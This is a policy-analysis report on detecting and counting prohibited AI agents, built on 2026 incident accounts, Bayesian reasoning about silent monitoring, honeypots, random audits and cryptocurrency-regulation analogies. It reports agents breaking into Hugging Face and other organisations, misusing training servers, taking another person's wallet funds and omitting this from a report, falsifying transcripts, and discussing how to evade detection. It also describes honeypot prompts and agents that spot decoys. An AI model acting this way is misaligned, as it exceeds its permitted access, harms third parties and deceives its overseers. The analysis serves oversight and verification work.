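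The moderator seems not to have passed the discovery on. The public learned of the episode on 4 September, 103 days after the first edit, because outside researchers looking for unauthorised agents had found the wiki in late August. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. A verifier would have wanted a report from the moderator in June, but a small volunteer site had no obvious place to send one.

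Both services had much more to notice than a government statistics website did in another case. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the website refused an agent's first request, but the agent got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI disclosed this in October, about four months later. There is no sign that the website's operator had raised an alarm. An automatic refusal may leave an entry in a log, but such refusals are routine on a public website, so someone would need a reason to look.

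### The cloud host that raised an alarm

ROME is the only case in the table in which a cloud host noticed first. Its developers, at a lab linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, described it in a study dated 31 December 2025, so the incident happened before 2026. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* explains that ROME, without being told to, used processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from the training servers.

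This evidence about hosts is encouraging, but it applies only in narrow circumstances. The host and the lab both had ties to Alibaba, so the alerts reached people who could find out what had caused them. The firewall detected attempts to probe an internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, both of which ordinary malicious software also produces. It therefore detected misuse of the servers, and the researchers worked out that an agent was behind it. Traffic from the translation firm's agent is mostly emails and finished manuals, which would give a similar firewall nothing to flag.

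### What developers noticed, and when they acted

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity in its research environment. OpenAI says responders traced this to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the store crashed, a second investigation found that someone or something had taken control of it with administrator powers. OpenAI took the store offline and fixed some of the weaknesses. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet a day later.

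OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents at the time. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not learn that its own agents might be responsible until after another alert on 19 July, about a different set of actions inside its systems. Software had flagged the agents' behaviour two weeks before the break-in, but nobody at the company understood that the agents were a danger to outsiders.

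If California's attorney general is right, OpenAI noticed faster in September. The state alleges that an agent escaped from its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state claims that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the claim.

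Cases that set off no alarm took months to find. In one, OpenAI asked a model to get a cryptocurrency trading app running on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. The model had no tokens to pay the fees, so it used someone else's wallet, whose access details were already public, and did not mention this in its final report. The tokens had little real value. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the model made the payment on 26 June and that it was discovered on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs. Anyone could have seen the payment on the public ledger within minutes, but the ledger did not show that the wallet's owner had never agreed to it.

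The delay was typical of OpenAI's cases. By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not discover or disclose most of them until months later. In October it added four cases from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September.

The dates reported for the Australian case fit this pattern. An agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The access was discovered in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. This sequence suggests that OpenAI found the access in its own records and that the portal's operators had missed it. California alleges more broadly that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'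 Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

Anthropic disclosed larger intrusions. Three versions of its Claude models broke into the production systems of three organisations during the misconfigured tests mentioned earlier, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the intrusions on 30 July and that the tests dated back to April. The earliest intrusion could therefore have gone unreported for about three months.

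The UK AI Security Institute was studying how its agents behaved, so it didn't have to discover their unauthorised actions afterwards. The agents took such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. The institute could calculate that rate because it knew the total number of runs. But the rate applies to the two models in those tests and is weak evidence of how often agents act without permission in ordinary use.

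### How people worked out whose agent it was

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matches made it very likely that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

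It is unclear whether Hugging Face had recognised the server's name as OpenAI's before the two companies spoke. If it had, it might have identified the developer without OpenAI's help, though probably more slowly. The police could also have asked the storage platform who had used the account, but that might have led them to the wrong person, because the agents had accessed it with somebody else's exposed credentials.

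The researchers who found the wiki had only outside evidence linking the edits to OpenAI. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link, such as "OpenAIResearcher". About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Someone on OpenAI's network visited the site on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and the edits stopped the next day. Each clue would be weak alone, since anyone can choose a username and Azure has many customers, but together they were persuasive. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites.

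Outsiders also reported some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software package service RubyGems, before OpenAI acknowledged them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Outsiders can evidently find unauthorised agents and sometimes name the developer. In the wiki case, however, the agents had written thousands of public messages, many under the developer's name.

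An agent identity regime would probably have changed little in the two main cases that involved break-ins. OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents from the internet, and Anthropic had not intended its models to have access, so neither company had a reason to give its agents IDs for use on websites. Even with IDs, the agents at Hugging Face could have withheld them. They were using exposed logins, so a service checking identities would have seen its own registered users.

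Signed requests might have helped on the wiki. The agents were not hiding their connection to OpenAI, and a valid signature would have given the moderator evidence to act on in June, which an unproven username did not. However, both sides would have had to take part, and a nearly abandoned wiki is unlikely to check signatures.

An ID could also have helped people find a responsible company faster without helping anyone notice the agent sooner, and noticing was the main difficulty in the cases that took longest to find. The owner of the test wallet, for example, would have had to notice the missing tokens before an ID could be of any use.

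### Lawsuits and investigations since October

Legal pressure has since produced a larger count of incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. The state says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

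If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the cases that OpenAI had counted. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California also says the total exceeds what outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is a good reason not to use the count to compare companies, since a company that looks harder will find more incidents, but it doesn't explain the gap between what OpenAI told the state and what it told the public.

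The subpoena worked on a company with offices, staff and assets in California, but it would have had much less force against a developer in a country that ignores Californian courts.

Arizona is investigating a case closer to the payment systems discussed earlier. On 18 November, Attorney General Kris Mayes announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", as quoted in NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She did not name the banks or the other companies, and the investigation may end without charges. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) adds that the authorities had not said what the agents did inside the banks or reported any affected customers.

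So far nobody has published who noticed the agents in this case, or how. If a bank was shown to have recognised one, the case would be valuable evidence, because banks are among the services the translation firm finds hardest to avoid. Reuters reported in October that large American banks were already blocking outside AI agents from operating in customers' accounts. Banks may therefore be watching for agents more closely than most services, but there are no public figures on how many they catch.

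### Which agents would not appear in this record

These cases are public because someone noticed the agent and, almost every time, a developer had records and cooperated. ROME's developers published their own study. OpenAI let METR's investigators into its offices and gave them more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI's records were imperfect. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

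The companies also decide much of what the public learns. Under the disclosure framework OpenAI published in September, any employee can request a report on an incident, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Each published report should include how the company discovered the behaviour, which would make later cases easier to compare if other companies did the same. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious.

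OpenAI's prominence in the record is therefore poor evidence that its agents misbehave more than others. The detection times also do not represent agents in general, because they come only from cases that somebody eventually detected. Estimating how many agents remain undetected is a separate problem.

The agents' owners also did little to conceal what happened in these cases. Some agents tried to hide what they were doing, and the wiki agents discussed ways to evade detection, but no owner was helping them. Their developers wanted to stop the behaviour once they understood it. A firm knowingly breaking a restriction would choose its agent's account names more carefully, and would have no reason to audit old runs and publish the results.

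Suppose the translation firm's agent used a manufacturer's exposed password to read a private price list. The manufacturer might notice an odd login and report it, as Hugging Face reported its intruder. But no AI developer would have a record of what the agent did, and the agent's host would have no duty to tell anyone. The four owners may have their own logs, but they would be unlikely to share them with a verifier whose rules they never accepted.

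## How much can a verifier conclude when nothing is detected?

Suppose the ban on unlicensed agents has been in force for a year, and participating services have reported no breaches. Throughout that year, the translation firm has been selling manuals to manufacturers in member states. The verifier knows only that no breaches were reported, and must decide how much this lowers the probability of a violation. Nobody has measured the relevant quantities for prohibited agents, so the numbers here are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

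### Why an empty record looks convincing

A verifier detects an action if it takes place on a participating service, which has probability c (coverage), and the service then flags it, which has probability s (sensitivity). With c = 0.6 and s = 0.3, each action has a 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 chance of detection and a 0.82 chance of going undetected.

If an agent takes n actions, and the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that it escapes notice every time is 0.82 multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one detection is therefore:

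1 − (1 − cs)^n

The formula gives an 18% chance of at least one detection after one action, 86% after ten and more than 99.9% after 50. The firm's agent sends a few dozen emails a day, so it would reach 50 actions in about two days. If the formula applied, even mediocre detectors with gaps in their coverage would find almost every rule-breaker within a week, and a year without a detection would be close to proof of compliance.

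### Why the formula misleads

The formula assumes that actions are independent, but the firm uses the same host, email provider and payment company every day. If none of them takes part, repeated actions do not make detection more likely.

Sensitivity has the same problem. A classifier that fails to recognise an agent one day will probably fail again the next, because the agent is still the same program. An average sensitivity of 0.3 could mean that services flag each agent 30% of the time, or that they always flag three agents in ten and never flag the rest.

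In the extreme case, 60% of rule-breakers use only participating services and the rest use none. The services always recognise 30% of the agents they deal with and never recognise the others. Average coverage is still 0.6 and the average recognition rate is still 0.3, but the chance of catching a given rule-breaker is 18% whether it acts once or a million times. With these averages, the chance of detection after 50 actions could be anywhere from 18% to more than 99.9%. Even 18% may be too high, because coverage is an average over all agents and rule-breakers may have moved most of their activity to services that don't participate.

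The reachable share, r, is a better starting point. If d is the chance that services eventually flag an agent that interacts with at least one of them, the chance of catching a rule-breaker is r × d, which can't exceed r. With a reachable share of 10%, a verifier with perfect detectors and unlimited time would find only one rule-breaker in ten.

Better classifiers raise d but not r, and published tests don't supply either number. Kang and colleagues, for example, got their perfect score on six agents that their classifier had been trained on.

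### How far silence should lower the estimate

Suppose the verifier starts with a 20% estimate that a given country contains a rule-breaker. Out of 100 such countries, 20 would contain one. If 60% of rule-breakers are reachable and the services are certain to catch those, they would find 12 and miss eight. They would also detect nothing in the other 80 countries. Eight of the 88 countries with no detection would therefore contain a rule-breaker, so by Bayes' rule, detecting nothing lowers the verifier's estimate from 20% to about 9%.

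If p is the starting probability, the general formula is:

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

With a reachable share of 10%, the services find two rule-breakers and miss 18. After a year with no detections, the probability of rule-breaking is 18 in 98, or about 18%, so a year of monitoring has barely lowered the estimate from 20%.

| Reachable share | Chance of a violation after silence, starting from 20% |
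|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1% |

These figures assume that services catch every rule-breaker they can reach. If they catch only half, a reachable share of 60% means they catch at most 30% of all rule-breakers, and the estimate falls only to about 15%.

A second year without a detection adds little evidence. In the 60% example, the services would have caught every rule-breaker within their reach in the first year, so any that remain are out of reach and will go undetected again. The estimate stays at 9% unless someone starts breaking the rule or an existing rule-breaker changes suppliers. A verifier that treated each year as independent evidence would wrongly lower its estimate to about 4% after two years and below 2% after three.

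The starting estimate is a judgement, and rival governments will judge differently. Suppose a trusting government starts with a 5% estimate that the other side is cheating, and a suspicious one starts with 50%. If the reachable share is 10%, a year without detections lowers their estimates to about 4.5% and 47%, so they still disagree. If the reachable share is 95%, their estimates fall to about 0.3% and 5%, which might be close enough for both to stay in the agreement.

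### Careless and deliberate rule-breakers

A verifier who assumes the same reachable share for everybody misses a large difference between careless rule-breakers, who have never heard of the licence, and deliberate ones, who are avoiding it. Suppose that of 1,000 countries, 150 have a careless rule-breaker, 50 have a deliberate one and 800 have neither. Over a year, services catch 90% of the careless and 10% of the deliberate. They then detect nothing in 860 countries, of which 15 have a careless rule-breaker and 45 have a deliberate one.

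When the services detect nothing in a country, the overall chance of a violation there falls from 20% to 7%, but the chance of a deliberate violation rises slightly, from 5% to 5.2%. This happens because the countries where the services do detect violations are mostly those with careless rule-breakers. Detecting nothing is therefore useful evidence that ordinary users are following the rule, but almost no evidence about whether a government or firm is deliberately breaking it.

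Deliberate rule-breakers can still make mistakes that expose their use of AI. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the attacker's language model and agent software because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. *AI Security 2026* (Sophos, 2026) calls a similar case unusual because someone had left the attack's development framework on a device, and adds that proving AI use in an attack remains difficult. Since these cases became known through the mistakes, it is unknown how many other attackers made no such mistake.

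### When most flags are wrong

So far the services have flagged only prohibited agents. Real classifiers also flag people, and people are far more numerous.

Suppose participating services handle 100 million human sessions and 1,000 sessions by prohibited agents in a month. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 900 of the prohibited sessions and 100,000 of the human ones. Under 1% of the 100,900 flags would be correct. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, the review would take almost 17,000 hours.

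For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. To show that a classifier achieved this rate, researchers would need to test it on about 330,000 human sessions without a false alarm. The largest human sample in the three studies in the earlier table had about 109.

Agents of any kind made up a tiny percentage of web traffic in 2025, despite growing very fast that year, according to a report summarised in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). The security company Human Security based the report on more than a quadrillion online interactions. More than 95% of AI-driven traffic, which also includes crawlers, went to retail, streaming and media, or travel. A bank or a small manufacturer may therefore see very few agents among its visitors, so an even larger share of its flags would be wrong.

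A service can reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases. Suppose that, among 100 million people and 1,000 prohibited sessions, a stricter setting flags one person in a million and 30% of the prohibited sessions. It would produce 100 false flags and 300 correct ones, so three-quarters of the flags would be right, but 70% of the prohibited sessions would be missed. A lack of flags may therefore partly reflect how strictly services have set their detectors. A verifier would need to know those settings to interpret the lack of flags, and services might be reluctant to disclose them.

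Another option is to act only when several services flag the same visitor. This works well if the services' mistakes are unrelated, but those that rely on pointer movements may all wrongly flag someone who navigates with a keyboard instead of a mouse.

### Estimating unseen agents from overlap

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They tag and release one sample, then catch a second and count how many of those fish have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the simplest version of this method, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, which researchers have also used to estimate the number of faults in software. If the samples contain n₁ and n₂ members and share n₁₂, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂.

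Suppose a group of websites finds 400 prohibited agents, a group of payment companies finds 300, and 60 appear on both lists. The websites found 60 of the payment companies' 300, or 20%. If their 400 are also 20% of all prohibited agents, the total is 2,000. The two lists contain 640 different agents, so both groups missed about 1,360.

The method assumes that every agent is equally likely to end up in a sample. Suppose instead that 1,000 of 2,000 prohibited agents avoid every participating service. Of the other 1,000, the websites detect 400 and the payment companies detect 300. If the two groups work independently, about 120 agents appear on both lists, and the estimate is 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000, which is correct for the agents within reach but leaves out all the others. The two lists would not reveal the error, because agents that neither group can detect don't affect the totals or the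 overlap.

Other kinds of dependence also distort the estimate. If both groups mostly find the same conspicuous agents, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If one group finds mostly shopping agents and the other mostly trading agents, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. If the groups find no agents in common, the formula gives no estimate.

*One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* (2017) warns that police arrests and hospital admissions are seldom random samples of hidden groups of people. Reports from participating services have the same problem, because an agent is more likely to be reported if it uses one of those services or behaves oddly. The paper also describes surveys that ask the general public how many members of a hidden group they know. A verifier could similarly ask manufacturers how many of their suppliers are agents, but the answers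 would leave out any agent that the purchasing clerk hadn't recognized as one.

There seems to be no published overlap estimate for AI agents. The nearest example is *Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017), which models an adversary who controls part of an anonymity network and wants to count the people who repeatedly visit a particular site. The adversary's estimate was reasonable for small enough groups of visitors, but far off when they made up just 1% of the network's users.

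### What decoys have found

A decoy, or honeypot, is a service that exists only to attract visitors its owner wants to study. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) ran one for AI agents that break into computers. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses, gave some of them names suggesting sensitive government systems, and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

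The servers displayed messages asking language models to run an unusual command. An ordinary attack script would ignore the request. A person might comply, but would need several seconds to read it and type. Because their test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, the researchers treated a visitor that complied quickly as a probable agent.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and eight attackers that may have been agents, or about one for every million attempts. At least one of the eight was probably a person, because it often waited more than ten seconds between commands. An earlier count in *Hunting for AI Hackers* listed seven attackers that passed only the first test, by complying with the messages, and one that also replied quickly enough. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593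 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones.

These numbers are probably too low even for the servers in the study, because an agent that ignored the messages would have looked like an ordinary script. Pasquini and colleagues note that agents are getting better at detecting and rejecting planted instructions, so the count could stay steady while the number of agents rises. The speed test may also exclude slower models. Some models took several seconds on Xu and Li's reading test, although that task was harder.

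Reworr and Volkov warn that they saw only a narrow range of attacks. Attackers who pursue well-protected or government systems may never try an easy public server. The figures also predate the incidents of 2026, and they cover only hacking, so they can't show how many agents sell manuals without a licence.

Fayolle and colleagues left decoy websites open for about three months between January and May 2026, apart from the weeks in which they ran their own tests. The visitors were mainly scrapers, search engines, AI companies' crawlers and security scanners, and none clearly matched the web agents in their study. The lack of a clear match is almost worthless as evidence about agents in general, because an agent doing a task had no reason to visit the sites. The researchers had deliberately not advertised them, and they showed little more than a clock and a form. Most visitors also didn't run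 the script that collected browser details, so the classifier had much less data to use.

Newer decoys are designed to collect more information about each visitor. Pasquini and colleagues built services that appear to hold valuable access keys and release them only after the visitor does something informative, such as naming its model or writing a short record of a software change. Models differ in how they phrase and organise such text. In laboratory tests with 15 models, the researchers identified the right one at least 90% of the time. They also identified the harness, the software around the model, in 92% of runs, though there were only four to choose from. When they told agents to give a false model name, the stated names were useless, but the writing still helped to identify the model.

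The researchers launched the attacks in those tests themselves, so the results show how well a decoy can classify an agent that takes the bait, not how many agents are active elsewhere. A careful agent may not take the bait. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that correctly identified common decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included clues, and 19% of the time without them. Decoys therefore also reach only some agents, and they may reach few of the attackers a verifier most wants to find.

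The translation firm would find it harder to avoid a decoy that resembled a customer. Suppose the verifier adds 100 fake manufacturers to a directory of 100,000 real ones, and the firm's agent picks names from the directory at random. Each offer that reaches a decoy would then imply about 1,000 offers to real companies. If none reached a decoy, the verifier could be 95% confident that unlicensed agents had sent fewer than about 3,000 offers.

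This would be a rare case where the verifier could measure how much to conclude from detecting nothing, but it depends on agents choosing decoys as often as real companies. Honest translators would write to the decoys too, so the verifier would still have to work out which offers came from agents. Bulk mailings would further complicate the calculation, since a single decision by a firm could produce thousands of offers.

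### Random audits

In a random audit, the verifier picks cases at random from a complete list and examines each thoroughly. For example, it could take the purchase records of manufacturers in member states, select 300 translated manuals and find out who produced each. The firm can't lower its chance of selection by changing its host or payment company, because the verifier selects from its customers' records.

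If none of the 300 audited manuals came from an unlicensed agent, the true share is probably below about 1%. If manufacturers buy 50,000 manuals a year, that could still be as many as 500 manuals. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the verifier would need 3,000 audits with no breach. Audits can therefore show that violations are uncommon, but they are poor at ruling out a rare one, even if one would be enough to do serious harm.

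Audits that find breaches can provide the number missing from the earlier calculation. Suppose they uncover 30 sales by unlicensed agents, and participating services had already flagged the agents behind three of them. This suggests that the services flag the agents behind about a tenth of such sales. This is the overlap method again, but the verifier chose one of the samples at random, which removes the main objection to the method. Thirty cases is a small sample, so the true figure could easily be a few per cent or more than 20%.

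Audits are weakest at the examination, where a foreign supplier can refuse to answer or claim that an employee did the translation. If 30 of the 300 audits end without a clear answer, the verifier can't exclude a violation rate of 10%. Random audits also need a list to draw from. Purchase records provide one for agents that sell things, but there is no list of the systems a spying state might enter or the sites an escaped agent might visit.

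### What counts as one agent

All these estimates assume that the verifier can tell whether two sightings are of the same agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary case set in 2030. A user lets an assistant improve her home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents, which use an outside mapping service. Months later, the FBI arrives because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

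Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they began as identical systems, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need. Thin identity connects an action to the human principal responsible for it. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the system that misbehaved.

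The unit a verifier should count depends on the rule. A licence applies to an operator, so 50 copies working for one unlicensed company are one breach, and thin identity is enough. Under a ban on self-copying, the verifier has to count each of the 50 copies. An agreement that limited "the number of agents" without defining the unit would let each government choose the definition that suited it.

Services mostly see accounts and addresses, which may correspond to neither unit. The wiki that OpenAI's agents took over had more than 3,700 account names. METR had to use OpenAI's internal records to estimate how many agents were involved at Hugging Face. The 14 "potential AI agents" on the decoy dashboard are 14 attempts from seven internet addresses. Six of those attempts came from two almost adjacent addresses, so a single attacker may have returned several times.

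Shared accounts can lead a service to undercount agents. If a company runs 100 agents through one login or payment wallet, the service may record a single customer.

Such mistakes greatly change overlap estimates. In the example with lists of 400 and 300, suppose the verifier recognises only 30 of the 60 agents that appear on both, because the rest used different names. The estimate doubles to 4,000, although the number of agents has not changed. If the verifier instead recognises all 60 but also wrongly matches 60 pairs of different agents because they run the same commercial product, the estimate falls to 1,000.

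As a legal solution, Arbel and colleagues propose a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own, with a digital certificate on every action it takes. A verifier could easily count such companies, but only the ones that registered, and Arbel and colleagues themselves argue that voluntary adoption won't be enough.

Suppose the translation firm's agent starts a new copy of itself for each order. A manufacturer deals with one supplier, the glossary is paid for from one wallet, and the payment company has one merchant account. One is the correct count if the rule bans unlicensed operators, but not if it limits copies. The host is the only outside company that could count the copies, and it doesn't report to anyone.

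## Can non-cooperating services and countries be brought in or cut off?

The translation firm's host reports to nobody because no law in its country requires it to. Member states could press that country to change its law, or apply their own rules to anyone who sells to their residents. They could also put pressure on outsiders through the banks and other companies they depend on, or try to cut them off. Governments and companies have tried these methods on cryptocurrency businesses, spammers and sellers of cyberattacks, with mixed results.

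### Pressing governments to change their laws

FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency in October 2018 and adopted detailed requirements in June 2019. It can't pass laws, so it and its regional partner bodies assess each country's laws and publish ratings. Since 2024, FATF has also published a table of the steps that countries with large cryptocurrency markets have taken. FATF says governments may treat every VASP from a country without effective licensing as high-risk, which gives those businesses a reason to want better laws.

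The Travel Rule, which makes VASPs pass on the names of payer and payee, has spread quickly on paper:

| FATF survey | Jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law | Share of those that answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 39% |
| 2024 | 65 | 69% |
| 2025 | 85 | 73% |
| 2026 | 91 | 83% |

The latest rise is smaller than it looks, because only 109 jurisdictions answered the question in 2026, down from 117. If 117 had answered and still only 91 had laws, the share would have been 78%. FATF did not independently verify the answers. Another 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in its network did not respond to the survey, and FATF assumes they have made no progress.

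Seven years after FATF adopted its requirements, 55 of the 91 jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law (60%) had taken no related supervisory or enforcement action, according to FATF's detailed figures. Its summary puts the share at almost half. FATF suggests that many of the laws are too new to have produced cases, which is plausible because most of them seem to date from after the 2023 survey.

A law in one country also can't make up for the lack of one in another. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) describes a Nigerian fraud investigation that traced money to several global VASPs. The investigators couldn't find out who had sent or received it, because the transaction data contained no names and the foreign companies and authorities didn't reply.

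Small financial centres, where businesses might otherwise go to avoid regulation, have a more encouraging record. The Bahamas is the only jurisdiction with FATF's top rating for its cryptocurrency rules. The Cayman Islands, Gibraltar and Seychelles all report having Travel Rule laws, and FATF's assessors rate all three as largely compliant. These ratings cover only the laws, but they suggest that peer pressure can lead places to regulate even when they have little reason of their own to do so.

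An agreement on agents would start from a weaker position than FATF did. FATF's network includes the United States and China, neither of which signed September's call for control of frontier AI. Banks also already had to identify their customers when FATF began, whereas the translation firm's government would have to create a duty for hosts to look for agents. As with the Travel Rule, passing the law wouldn't show that anyone was enforcing it.

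### What happens under a ban

Some governments have banned virtual asset service providers (VASPs) instead of regulating them. In 2026, 21 jurisdictions reported a complete ban and 12 a partial one. The share of respondents reporting a ban rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026, which FATF describes as a steady increase. But 33 jurisdictions reported a ban in both 2025 and 2026, so the share rose in the last year only because fewer jurisdictions answered.

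FATF gives differing accounts of how well these countries enforce their bans. According to its report's summary, they have made no progress in acting against illegal VASPs. But according to the body of the report, 16 of the 21 jurisdictions with complete bans said they had taken such action, up from 9 of 17 a year earlier. In a statement on the report, FATF (2026) says only that countries with bans still have trouble identifying and punishing illegal VASPs.

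The detailed figures are better evidence than the summary of whether authorities act at all, because the summary gives no count to support its claim. But they don't show how effective the action is, since a country that shut down one illegal exchange would count the same as one that shut down a hundred. They also don't show how many illegal businesses the authorities never found.

Nigeria's experience suggests why non-cooperating services are hard to find. From 2021 to 2023, the country in effect barred its banks from dealing with virtual asset service providers (VASPs). This suppressed regulated activity but pushed users towards offshore platforms. A 2025 law then gave the securities regulator clear authority to license VASPs. Nigerian banks can now check whether a VASP has a licence before they open an account for it, and the banks' reports of suspicious transactions help the government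 assess the risks.

A complete ban on agents could have the same drawback, because it would leave no licensed operators to keep records, answer questions or report competitors. The government would have to find everything itself. A narrow ban, such as one on agents that copy themselves, would avoid much of this problem if other agents could still get licences, but services would have to tell banned agents from permitted ones.

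### Licensing by where the customers are

An offshore virtual asset service provider (VASP) serves customers in a country where it is neither incorporated nor located. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) requires countries to license VASPs created or based on their territory, and lets them extend the requirement to any VASP that serves their residents. Licensing VASPs based on where their customers live doesn't depend on the VASP's home government, so this approach would suit a group of states dealing with foreign AI agents.

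FATF has published two figures for how many countries use this approach. The March 2026 report gives 46%, or 37 of the 80 jurisdictions with a licensing requirement in the 2025 survey. The July update gives "more than a third". In the 2026 survey, 39 of 114 jurisdictions applied both tests and another four applied only the customer-based one, for a total of 43, or 38%. The number of countries using the approach therefore seems to have grown slightly, and the share fell because the later survey counted many more jurisdictions.

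Getting offshore companies to respond has been harder than writing the rules:

| Country | What the authorities did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Warned Binance to stop serving residents without registration | Binance bought a registered Japanese VASP, moved its Japanese customers there and ended their trading on its global platform by 30 November 2023 |
| United States | Prosecuted OKX's Seychelles company for operating without registration | It pleaded guilty in February 2025 and agreed to pay more than $504 million |
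| New Zealand | Asked 20 offshore VASPs about their business there | Twelve disputed that the country's rules applied to them |
| United Kingdom | Surveyed 150 firms before new rules on advertising took effect | Only 24 replied |

Binance and OKX are among the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges and have a lot of revenue to protect, so their cases are poor evidence of how a four-person firm would respond to a letter from a foreign regulator. OKX's official policy was to block American customers, but its staff advised some of them to give false information, so the written policy would have misled a regulator that relied on it.

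When companies have ignored regulators, governments have turned to the businesses that connect those companies to their customers. In early 2025, Japan asked Apple and Google to remove apps from some unregistered virtual asset service providers. Britain has made more than 60 such requests and issued over 2,300 alerts about illegal promotions. India has had 85 web addresses taken down. These steps make an offshore service harder to find, but the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) doesn't report how many customers stopped using one as a result.

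A customer-based licence would probably cover the translation firm, because its agent writes to manufacturers in member states. Argentina's cryptocurrency rules, for example, require any firm that clearly directs a service at residents to register. The European Union makes an exception when the customer starts the relationship entirely on their own initiative. If member states copied that exception, the firm would not need a licence to sell to a manufacturer who heard of it from a friend. The firm also has no app to remove. Its customers' banks would be a better place to apply pressure, but the banks would first need a reason to suspect the firm.

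A case in Estonia shows how a licensed company's records can expose an unlicensed one. An offshore virtual asset service provider opened accounts at a licensed Estonian provider by posing as private individuals. The accounts traded very frequently and at repetitive intervals, and their email addresses contained the name of an automated trading platform. Estonia's financial intelligence unit later confirmed that the platform had no licence in any country. The licensed company had treated the accounts as ordinary customers, so its records helped only once someone examined them. Similar patterns might reveal an agent working through its owner's account, although a lawful trading script could produce them too.

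Finding out who is behind an account can take much longer. FATF reports that requests for information about offshore virtual asset service providers can take months, and in some cases up to a year, because a company may redirect investigators from one country to another. A verifier might therefore have to decide whether to renew an agreement before learning who had broken it.

### Companies that outsiders still need

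Spammers are one example of outsiders who relied on a few companies. In 2011, academic researchers bought goods advertised in spam and identified the businesses behind the sales. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for 95% of the products, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). Spammers rarely changed banks. They could buy a new domain name for under a dollar, but the researchers found no payment company that would open a merchant account in less than five days.

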